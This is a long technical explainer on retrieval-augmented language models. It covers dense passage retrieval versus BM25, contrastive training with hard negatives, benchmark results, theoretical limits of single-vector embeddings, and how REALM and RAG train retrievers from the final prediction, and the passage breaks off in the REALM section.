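# Retrieval-augmented language models: how DPR, RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder, RETRO and later designs use retrieved text, and what each gains

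## What is retrieval augmentation, and which choices define a design?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, most often by predicting the next word from the words before it. A retrieval-augmented language model also searches a text store, an external collection of text such as Wikipedia or a large web crawl, and uses what it finds to predict or to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the abbreviation RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, as the name of one particular model. People now commonly use it for a simpler practice, in which a program searches for relevant text and pastes it into the prompt of an existing model.

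In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write an ordinary model with weights $\theta$ as $y = f_\theta(x)$, which computes the output $y$ from the input $x$ alone. A retrieval-augmented model first uses $x$ to find text $z$ in the store, then computes $y = f_\theta(x, z)$. Designs differ in what $z$ is, how often the model retrieves it, how it enters $f$, and whether $\theta$ is trained to use it.

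### Why keep facts outside the weights?

A language model trained on a lot of text stores facts in its weights. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that supplies "pound" as the missing word in a sentence about the United Kingdom's currency. Such a fact is hard to locate in the network, and the network's size limits how many facts it can store.

The first motive for a separate store was model size. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* that adding parameters increases both the computation for each prediction and the amount of training data a model memorises. A store adds memory without the extra computation. The case for one is strongest for rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents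 that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depends on that count. They estimate that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Zettlemoyer's lecture *Retrieval-augmented Language Models* puts their figure for matching humans at 100 quintillion parameters. Only the direction of that estimate deserves much trust, because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from the largest model in the study, which had 176 billion parameters.

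Retrieval also makes a model's knowledge easier to update. Editing the retrieval store is enough to change what it holds, while changing what the weights hold takes more training. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main drawbacks of large models. An edit can also remove a document for copyright or privacy reasons, provided the model was not also trained on it.

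The last motive is provenance, meaning evidence of where an answer came from. A system with a store can display the passages it used, and a reader can check them. Displaying a passage does not prove that the answer follows from it, and Asai and colleagues report that models with retrieved text in the prompt often produce statements the text does not support.

### One question, from store to answer

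The standard pipeline has a slow part that runs once and a fast part that runs for every question. For the slow part, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and split the remaining text into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words. This gave 21,015,324 passages, each preceded by its article's title. An encoder network turned every passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and a software library arranged the vectors into an index, a data structure for finding nearby vectors quickly.

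A second encoder turns a question, such as "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", into a vector of the same length. The retriever then finds the $k$ passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector, where $k$ is typically 20 to 100. Ideally, one of them is about the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron". That passage does not contain the words "bad guy", so a keyword search could easily miss it.

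The reader, the component that produces the answer, takes in the question and the passages. An extractive reader selects a stretch of words from one of the passages, in this case "Sauron". A generative reader writes the answer itself, and can use knowledge stored in its weights if the passages don't help. An extractive reader can't answer correctly if none of the retrieved passages contains the answer, so researchers also score the retriever separately, by top-$k$ accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ passages contains the answer.

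### The networks underneath

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of network used in all the designs here, holds one vector per token and revises these vectors layer by layer. In self-attention, it scores every token against every other token in the text, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and updates each vector with a weighted mix of information from the rest. A text of $n$ tokens therefore needs about $n^2$ scores. A passage of 130 tokens needs 16,900 scores, while twenty such passages in a single input need 6.76 million, which is four hundred times as many. Much of the variety among retrieval designs comes from attempts to avoid this quadratic growth.

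Cross-attention connects two different texts. Let $h$ be the vector of the current output token, and let the rows of the matrix $Y$ be the vectors of the encoded tokens of another text. With learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the simplest version, as Borgeaud and colleagues write it, is

$$\text{CA}(h, Y) = \text{softmax}(Y K Q^{\top} h)\, Y V.$$

The softmax turns the scores, one per token of $Y$, into weights, and the result is the weighted sum of the rows of $YV$. For an output of fixed length, computation grows only in proportion to the length of $Y$.

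An encoder-decoder model, such as T5 or BART, uses both mechanisms. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and its decoder generates the output token by token, using cross-attention to those vectors. A decoder-only model, such as the GPT series, treats input and output as one sequence and has no cross-attention unless a designer adds it. BERT is encoder-only, so it produces vectors rather than text, which suits it to retrievers and extractive readers.

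Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge collection of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of examples of the target task, such as questions with their answers. A component is called frozen during a stage if its weights stay fixed.

### Tasks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of tasks that people could not reasonably do without looking things up. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. Its open-domain version keeps only questions with answers of up to five tokens and gives the system no document to start from. TriviaQA consists of questions from trivia and quiz-league websites. In FEVER, the system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and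 colleagues, 2020) combines eleven datasets, including these three, and ties them all to one Wikipedia snapshot of 5.9 million articles. It covers fact checking, question answering, dialogue, linking names to their Wikipedia pages and filling in facts about an entity. It also has stricter scores that give credit for an answer only if the system finds the right supporting page as well, and the first systems did poorly on them.

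The usual score for short answers is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one after lowercasing and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. It is strict and can mark correct answers wrong. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) reviewed 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and judged that only 62% were actually wrong. One rejected answer was "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", when the accepted answer was "kate mulgrew".

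For running text, researchers score the probabilities themselves. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens. Two models that cut text into different tokens are not comparable on this scale. Bits per byte avoids the problem by adding up the negative base-2 log-probabilities of the whole text and dividing by its length in bytes. If tokens average four bytes, a perplexity of 16, which is four bits per token, comes to one bit per byte.

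### How far do weights alone get?

All the arguments for a store assume that weights are a poor place for facts. Roberts and colleagues tested this directly. They took T5 models that had learned to fill in missing stretches of web text and fine-tuned them on questions and answers, without any documents. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and such models are still called closed-book models.

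On Natural Questions, the score rose with model size, from 25.9 at 220 million parameters to 28.5 at 770 million, 30.4 at 3 billion and 32.6 at 11 billion. The largest model looks nothing up, yet it came close to the 33.3 scored by the best 2019 retrieval system in the comparison. It gained less than seven points over the smallest model with fifty times the parameters. On TriviaQA, the same increase in size raised the score far more, from 23.8 to 42.3.

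Further pre-training with salient span masking, which Guu and colleagues had introduced, also helped. This method trains the model to fill in a name or date blanked out of a Wikipedia sentence. It raised the largest model's score to 34.8 on Natural Questions and from 42.3 to 51.0 on TriviaQA. Random masking on the same sentences brought no significant gain, so the improvement came from the choice of what to mask rather than from the extra Wikipedia text.

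Two sets of scores have been published for this experiment. Lewis and colleagues quote 34.5 for the 11-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions and 36.6 with salient span masking, and these became the baselines that retrieval systems tried to exceed. The final version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues gives lower scores, 32.6 and 34.8, because they trained on 90% of the questions and held out the rest to choose the best checkpoint. The released checkpoints were trained on all of the questions, according to the Hugging Face model card *t5 small ssm nq*, and the table on Hugging Face lists 36.6 for the 11-billion version. The difference in training data probably explains most of the gap. TriviaQA scores also vary because two test sets are in common use. The same T5 model, without the extra pre-training, scores 42.3 on one and 50.1 on the other.

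A language model can store enough knowledge in its weights to achieve a respectable score without retrieval. But Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the closed-book model doesn't show where an answer came from, that training doesn't guarantee it will learn a given fact, and that there is no direct way to correct or delete one. When the model is unsure, it makes up a plausible answer.

### Four choices

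Four choices describe nearly all the designs that add a store, however different those designs look. Asai and colleagues sort the field in much the same way.

One design choice is the unit of retrieval. Most designs retrieve passages, but the kNN-LM of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Through Memorization*, retrieves single tokens along with the contexts in which they occurred. Its index needs an entry for every token, and Khandelwal and colleagues count about 2.87 billion tokens in English Wikipedia, over a hundred times the number of 100-word passages. Passage length is a compromise, because a short passage can be ambiguous and a long one takes more computation to encode. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggest about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summarising long documents, but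 acknowledge that there is no general rule.

Another design choice is how often the model retrieves. Retrieving once is enough for a short answer. But a long text changes topic as it goes on, and passages that suited the first paragraph may be useless by the fifth. RETRO, the model of Borgeaud and colleagues, therefore retrieves for each chunk of 64 tokens, and kNN-LM retrieves for every token. For a text of 2,048 tokens, RETRO makes 32 searches and kNN-LM makes 2,048. More frequent retrieval tends to improve predictions, but it always takes more computation.

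A model can use retrieved text in three main ways. Adding the text to the input works with any model, but the computation for self-attention grows quadratically with input length. Bringing it in through cross-attention in the middle layers scales better but requires training new layers. Retrieved text can also bypass the network and adjust the output probabilities directly, as in kNN-LM. Wu and colleagues add a newer, fourth method, which stores external knowledge in small sets of add-on weights and merges the relevant ones into the model. These categories can overlap. For example, Fusion-in-Decoder (Izacard and Grave, 2020, *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*) feeds passages to the encoder as ordinary input, but its decoder combines them through cross-attention.

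The last choice is which parts to train. The passage encoder is awkward to train because changing its weights makes every vector in the index out of date, so the whole store must be encoded again, which is called an index refresh. Asai and colleagues class both REALM and RAG as joint training of retriever and reader, but the two treat the passage encoder differently. Guu and colleagues refreshed REALM's index throughout pre-training, while Lewis and colleagues froze RAG's passage encoder and trained only the query encoder and the reader.

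The table compares the main designs on these four choices. Atlas is a later model that combines the Fusion-in-Decoder reader with a trained retriever. Prompt-based retrieval refers to methods that leave an existing language model unchanged.

| Design | Unit | How often | Where the text enters | What is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR with a reader | Passage | Once | Input | Both encoders; the reader separately |
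| REALM | Passage | Once | Input | Retriever and reader, with index refresh in pre-training; passage encoder frozen in fine-tuning |
| RAG | Passage | Once | Input | Query encoder and reader; passage encoder frozen |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Passage | Once | Encoder input, combined by the decoder's cross-attention | Reader; retriever frozen |
| Atlas | Passage | Once | As in Fusion-in-Decoder | Retriever and reader, with index refresh in pre-training |
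| kNN-LM | Token | Every token | Output probabilities | Nothing further |
| Prompt-based retrieval | Passage | Once, or every few tokens | Input | Usually nothing |
| RETRO | Chunk of 64 tokens and its continuation | Every chunk | Cross-attention in the middle layers | Language model; retriever frozen |

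## How does Dense Passage Retrieval find relevant text?

Until 2020, most systems that answered questions from a large text collection found passages by matching keywords. Karpukhin and colleagues built DPR, which compares learned vectors instead. RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder both used DPR, so its strengths and weaknesses carried over to them.

### Ranking by keywords

The standard keyword method is BM25. It gives a passage $p$ this score for a question $q$:

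$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|p|/L\big)}$$

Here $f(t,p)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|p|$ is the passage's length and $L$ is the average passage length in the store. The inverse document frequency, $\text{IDF}(t)$, is larger for words that occur in fewer passages, so "Sauron" counts for far more than "the". The constant $b$ sets how much the score is reduced for long passages, and $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With $k_1=0.9$, as Karpukhin and colleagues used, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes its IDF. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times its IDF, and further repetition can't raise the contribution above 1.9 times its IDF. An inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, makes the search fast.

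BM25's formula doesn't represent meaning, so the word "villain" in the passage about Sala Baker doesn't raise its score when the question asks about a "bad guy". Karpukhin and colleagues give another example, "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?" BM25's top passage was about British Cycling and repeated the names of both countries, while DPR's was about the Irish Sea.

BM25, which matches exact words, does better than DPR when a question depends on a rare name. For the question of who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones, BM25 found a passage containing the character's name and the actor, while DPR returned the biography of a Norwegian actor unconnected to the role.

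### Two encoders and an index

DPR's two encoders are BERT networks with separate weights. Each input begins with a special token, and the network's final vector at that token stands for the whole text. In symbols, the score is

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p).$$

DPR compares the question with a passage only in this last step, when it takes the dot product of their vectors. A cross-encoder, a network that takes both texts as one input, can compare them word by word and judges relevance better. But it would have to run 21 million times for each question, once per passage, whereas the dot product uses passage vectors computed in advance.

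The raw vectors take up $21{,}015{,}324 \times 768 \times 4$ bytes at 32 bits per number, or about 65 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server. Comparing a question with every passage would take about 16 billion multiplications. FAISS, an open-source library for searching vectors, avoids most of them. In the configuration used for DPR, it links each vector to nearby vectors in a graph, and a search follows the links towards the question's vector. The search can miss a near neighbour, but it is fast. Karpukhin and colleagues measured 995 questions per second, compared with 23.7 for BM25, but the BM25 figure is for a single processor thread, so the two speeds are not directly comparable.

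DPR's index takes longer to build than BM25's. Encoding the passages took 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and indexing the vectors took another 8.5 hours on one server. BM25's keyword index of the same text took about half an hour.

### Learning which passages belong to a question

The encoders must be trained on examples before their dot products are useful for ranking. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) introduced ORQA, a system that obtained these examples from unlabelled text through the inverse cloze task. This task takes a sentence out of a passage, treats it as a question and trains the retriever to find the passage it came from. ORQA then trained its question encoder and reader together on real questions and answers. It was the first dense retriever (one that compares learned vectors) to beat BM25 at open-domain question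 answering.

Karpukhin and colleagues had doubts about this recipe. The pre-training is expensive, an ordinary sentence may be a poor substitute for a question, and ORQA's passage encoder never trains on real questions at all. They skipped the inverse cloze task and fine-tuned both encoders on pairs of questions and relevant passages. Where a dataset had answers but no marked passages, they used BM25's highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. On Natural Questions this substitution lowered accuracy by only about a point. (Later designs can do without marked passages by training the retriever on the language model's own loss or on signals from the reader.)

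For a question $q$ with relevant passage $p^+$ and irrelevant passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$, called negatives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a softmax over the scores assigns to the right passage. Training raises the score of the right passage relative to the others.

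The negatives come almost free. In a batch of several questions, each question's relevant passage serves as a negative for all the others. Take a batch of three, with invented scores and the right passages in bold:

| Question | Sala Baker passage | Dalai Lama passage | *Family Guy* passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings? | **4** | 1 | 2 |
| Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born? | 1 | **5** | 1 |
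| Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy? | 2 | 1 | **2** |

For the first question, the right passage gets probability $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^2)=0.84$, and the loss is 0.17. For the second, the probability is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. For the third, the passage about Baker, another performer, scores as high as the right one, so the probability is only 0.42 and the loss is 0.86. This training step therefore mostly lowers the Meg question's score with the Baker passage and raises its score with the right one.

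Encoding three questions and their three passages gives nine question-passage pairs, and DPR's batch of 128 questions and 128 passages gives 16,384. On the development questions of Natural Questions, training with seven negative passages per question, drawn from the whole training set, gave a top-20 accuracy of 63.1%. Drawing the seven from the same batch instead gave 69.1%, and using the other 127 passages in the batch gave 73.0%.

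Most of these negatives are easy to reject, because a passage about a Dalai Lama has little in common with a question about a cartoon. DPR therefore adds a hard negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer, so the encoders have to learn more than the topic. Adding one such passage per question and sharing it across the batch raised top-20 accuracy from 73.0% to 78.0% and top-5 accuracy from 55.8% to 65.8%. In a smaller batch, a second hard negative per question brought no further gain.

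Hard negatives are risky because many of them are relevant passages that nobody marked. In MS MARCO, a large dataset of Bing queries, an average of 1.1 passages per question are marked as relevant, out of a collection of 8.8 million. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked top-ranked unmarked passages and found that 70% were relevant. Training on these as negatives teaches the encoders to reject good passages. Qu and colleagues therefore trained a cross-encoder as a filter and kept only the hard negatives that it classified as irrelevant with high confidence. They also used the cross-encoder to label passages for new questions. To provide more negatives, they shared passage vectors between GPUs, so that with $A$ GPUs and $B$ questions on each, every question has $AB-1$ negatives.

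### What DPR gained

The table gives test results from Karpukhin and colleagues, with a separate DPR model trained for each dataset. WebQuestions and CuratedTREC are small sets of factual questions. Annotators wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph.

| Dataset | BM25, top-20 accuracy | DPR, top-20 accuracy | BM25 and reader, EM | DPR and reader, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
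| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

DPR outperformed BM25 on the development questions of Natural Questions after training on only 1,000 examples, and its accuracy kept rising as the training set grew to the full 59,000.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two causes for DPR's loss to BM25 on SQuAD. Annotators who have just read a paragraph reuse its words, which favors BM25. The questions also come from only about 500 articles, so they are a skewed training sample. The first cause matters for judging the other rows, because people who type a question into Google usually haven't read the answer. Lee and colleagues had already concluded that learned retrieval is crucial when the questioner does not know the answer.

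DPR scored 41.5 end to end on Natural Questions, compared with 33.3 for ORQA. The retriever probably doesn't account for all of the difference. With BM25 supplying the passages, the DPR pipeline scored 32.6 and the BM25 baseline of Lee and colleagues scored 26.5, so the newer pipeline was about six points better even without dense retrieval. Still, DPR's result shows that elaborate pre-training was unnecessary. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained the question encoder and reader jointly, as in ORQA, they got 39.8, no better than with separate training.

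The BM25 baseline was also too weak. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) closely reproduced DPR's accuracy but obtained better BM25 results on every dataset. On CuratedTREC, BM25's top-20 accuracy rose from 70.9% to 80.7%, slightly above that of the DPR model trained only on that dataset. In the replication, adding the two retrievers' scores together also gave larger gains than the original paper reported. DPR still beats BM25 on Natural Questions, but by closer to 16 points than 19 in later work.

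### Rare names and unfamiliar domains

Karpukhin and colleagues concluded that dense retrieval could replace keyword search, but DPR's difficulty with the name "Thoros of Myr" was an early sign of a weakness. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this weakness systematically in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into plain questions of 24 types, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR trained on Natural Questions had a top-20 accuracy of 49.7%, compared with 72.0% for BM25. Training DPR on four datasets raised its accuracy only to 56.7%. On birthplace questions, the DPR trained on Natural Questions alone scored 25.4% and BM25 scored 75.3%.

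DPR did well for the most common names but got rapidly worse as names became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. This is a problem for retrieval augmentation, because models need retrieved text most for rare facts.

Training on birthplace questions raised accuracy on that type to 73.9%, even though the people in the training and test questions had no name tokens in common. So DPR can handle unfamiliar names once it has learned the type of question. Most of the gain depends on training the passage encoder, which gave 72.8% when trained alone, compared with 45.4% for the question encoder alone. A plot of the vectors suggests this is because the birthplace passages were tightly clustered before this training, which made it hard for any question vector to separate them. The training also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

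DPR also did poorly in domains it wasn't trained on. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested retrievers, without further training, on the 18 datasets of the *BEIR* benchmark, which include biomedical questions, financial questions and news. They measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. DPR scored 47.7% below BM25 on average and beat it only on Natural Questions, which was in DPR's training data.

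Part of this failure comes from how DPR was trained rather than from dense retrieval in general. TAS-B, a dual encoder trained on MS MARCO with stronger models as teachers, came within 2.8% of BM25 on average. The test was also somewhat unfair to dense retrievers, because annotators judged documents chosen partly by keyword systems, and unjudged documents counted as irrelevant. When Thakur and colleagues added the missing judgments for a COVID-19 dataset, DPR rose from 0.332 to 0.445, still well below BM25, which rose from 0.656 to 0.668.

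Two slower designs beat BM25 on average. One reranked BM25's top 100 documents with a cross-encoder and scored 11% higher. The other, ColBERT, scored 2.5% higher. It stores a vector for every token. For each token in the question, it finds the highest dot product with any token in the document, then adds these up to score the document. This preserves some of BM25's word-by-word matching, but ColBERT needed 20 GB for a million documents, while DPR needed 3 GB.

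### What can a single vector represent?

Better training might fix all of these problems, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a retriever using vectors of fixed length still couldn't return every possible combination of documents.

Suppose there are $n$ documents, and that for every set of $k$ of them some query ranks those $k$ above the rest by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. All vectors have length one. Take two different sets. The first contains a document $i$ that the second lacks, and the second contains a document $j$ that the first lacks. One query must score $i$ above $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the other must do the reverse. Because two unit vectors differ by at most 2, this forces the two query vectors to lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. There is only room for a limited number of such points in $d$ dimensions.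 Balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap, and they all fit in one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

For ten million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is 14 dimensions when $k=2$, 521 when $k=100$ and 4,257 when $k=1{,}000$. The widest vectors in research use have about 4,096 dimensions. The bound is therefore a serious limit only for systems that must be able to return any large set of passages, not for questions with one or two relevant passages.

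To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents list things a person likes, and its 1,000 queries each ask who likes one of them. Each query has two right answers, drawn from a pool of 46 documents so that nearly every possible pair occurs. The best single-vector models ranked less than 20% of the right documents in their top 100. BM25 was almost perfect, but it relied on the queries and documents sharing words. When synonyms replaced the original words in a 46-document version, BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3.

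Dimension is a poor explanation for these failures. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that $2k+1$ dimensions always suffice to rank the right $k$ documents first, which makes five for LIMIT. This result doesn't contradict the bound, because it allows the gap to be so small that it would not survive noise. But a usable gap also takes few dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to come within a constant factor of the largest gap possible at any dimension. For a fixed $k$, the requirement therefore grows only logarithmically with $n$, the number of documents in the store.

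The more likely bottleneck is learning to map each query to a good vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors of 20 datasets and used the right answers to compute the best vector they could find for each query. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every dataset, while real query encoders rarely reached 50%. The comparison makes the document vectors look better than they are, because the query vectors were chosen using the right answers. Some encoders were also trained on fewer than 100 queries. Even so, the results rule out the document vectors as the main obstacle on those datasets.

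Studies disagree on how much training helps on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about different things, and it still found only 2.8% of the right documents in its top ten. Archish S and colleagues split the data at random and reached about 40%, but their model then lost more than 40% of its recall on MS MARCO. Multi-vector models such as ColBERT reached 98% and lost almost none of their earlier performance. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) gives theoretical support for this advantage by constructing tasks for which a single vector must be exponentially long, while a set of vectors of moderate total size is enough.

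### Retrievers of 2025 and 2026

Recent dual encoders keep DPR's dot product but change almost everything else. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which Wikum and colleagues tested, starts from a language model with about 4 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for DPR's BERT. It takes its vector of 2,560 numbers from the last token and puts an instruction describing the task before the query. At full precision, its vectors for DPR's 21 million passages would take about 215 GB, so large search systems usually shorten or compress such vectors.

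The table sets scores for Qwen3-Embedding from *The Fusion Tax* (2026) beside the 2021 scores from Thakur and colleagues, all in nDCG@10.

| Dataset | DPR | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research | 0.332 | 0.656 | 0.892 |
| Nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus) | 0.189 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 0.112 | 0.236 | 0.467 |
| Counter-arguments (ArguAna) | 0.175 | 0.315 | 0.674 |
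| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.248 | 0.789 | 0.872 |
| Citation prediction (SciDocs) | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.227 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.318 | 0.665 | 0.699 |

The newer model beats BM25 on all seven, so the 2021 conclusion about dense retrieval in new domains is out of date. The size of its lead may be overstated, however, since Weller and colleagues warn that developers often overfit to the queries in public benchmarks. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also reports that off-the-shelf retrievers still have blind spots for particular rare entities.

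Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, give some idea of whether to enlarge the vectors, the model or the training set. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, found that longer vectors keep improving results on tasks similar to the training task, with diminishing returns. On less similar tasks the effect was less predictable and sometimes harmful. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, trained 35 BERT-type retrievers and found that the lowest loss a model reaches is proportional to $N^{-0.16}U^{-0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer and $U$ is the number of distinct training examples. Doubling the data cuts the loss by about 14%, and doubling the model cuts it by about 10%. But more data also takes more training steps, so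 they estimate that enlarging the model is 1.46 times as efficient as adding data for a given amount of fine-tuning computation. Their largest model was only the size of DPR's encoders, so the ratio may not hold for models like Qwen3.

Many current systems also fetch more candidates than they need, sometimes from both BM25 and a dense retriever, and rerank them with a stronger model instead of relying on a single dot product. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46-document version of LIMIT with all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best embedding model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the right documents. But no model can read 21 million passages for every question, so a reranker still depends on a fast retriever to include the right passage among the candidates.

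## How can a model learn to retrieve when nobody marks the right passage?

DPR learned from questions paired with relevant passages, but most tasks come without such pairs. Question datasets usually include only the answers, and plain text has no questions. REALM and RAG therefore train the retriever on the final prediction, raising a passage's score when it helps the language model predict the right output.

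### The passage as an unobserved variable

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct output and $z$ a passage. Both models treat the passage as a latent document, a variable that nobody observes, and sum over its possible values:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The retriever computes $p(z\mid x)$, a softmax over the dot products $f(x,z)$ of the input and passage vectors. The reader computes $p(y\mid x,z)$, the probability it assigns to the correct output given the input and that one passage. Training adjusts both networks to raise $\log p(y\mid x)$, which requires only input-output pairs.

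REALM's store has 13 million passages, too many to run the reader on for every example. So both models keep only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, and implementations usually compute the softmax over those alone. Guu and colleagues consider this approximation reasonable as long as nearly all other passages have a probability close to zero.

### Which passages gain

The gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Only $p(z\mid x)$ depends on the retriever's weights, so for those weights

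$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_z\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(z\mid x,y)$, the probability of the passage once the correct output is known. Differentiating the softmax shows that $\nabla\log p(z\mid x)$ is the gradient of the passage's own score, $\nabla f(x,z)$, minus the average of such gradients over all passages, weighted by their probabilities. Substituting this and collecting terms leaves

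$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_z r(z)\,\nabla f(x,z),\qquad r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x).$$

Training raises a passage's score when $r(z)$ is positive and lowers it when $r(z)$ is negative. Since $p(y\mid x)$ is the average of $p(y\mid x,z)$ over passages, weighted by the retriever's probabilities, $r(z)$ is positive only if the passage makes the output more likely than that average.

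One of Guu and colleagues' examples has a blank in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", where the missing word is "pyramidion". With three candidate passages and invented probabilities, the update looks like this:

| Passage | $p(z\mid x)$ | $p(y\mid x,z)$ | $p(z\mid x,y)$ | $r(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the pyramids | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| How builders used a pyramidion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | +0.42 |
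| The food pyramid | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The average prediction is $p(y\mid x)=0.25$. Only the second passage gives $y a higher probability than this, so training raises only that passage's score. The first passage's score falls the most because the retriever had given it the most weight. The three values of $r(z)$ always add up to zero because $r(z)=p(z\mid x,y)-p(z\mid x)$ and both distributions sum to one.

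Suppose one passage makes the correct output certain and all the others make it impossible. Then $p(z\mid x,y)$ is 1 for that passage and 0 for the others, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary supervised training with that passage marked as relevant. In less clear-cut cases, $p(z\mid x,y)$ acts as a soft label spread over several passages, based partly on how well the reader predicts the correct output from each.

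The label can be wrong, however. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* describes a question about the number of districts in Alabama, to which the answer is "seven". An extractive reader can pick that word out of a passage listing Alabama among seven states that tax food, even though the passage is no evidence for the answer. The update to a passage's score is also proportional to $p(z\mid x)$, so the score hardly changes when the retriever assigns the passage a very low probability, and a passage outside the top $k$ has no direct effect on the gradient.

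### Filling in blanks with a search

REALM applies this objective during pre-training, before the model is trained on any questions. It masks part of a sentence, searches Wikipedia with the incomplete sentence as the query, and has a BERT reader predict the missing words from the sentence and one passage at a time. It then sums the predictions over eight candidate passages and updates both the retriever and the reader. Guu and colleagues ran 200,000 steps with 512 sentences per step, or about 100 million sentences.

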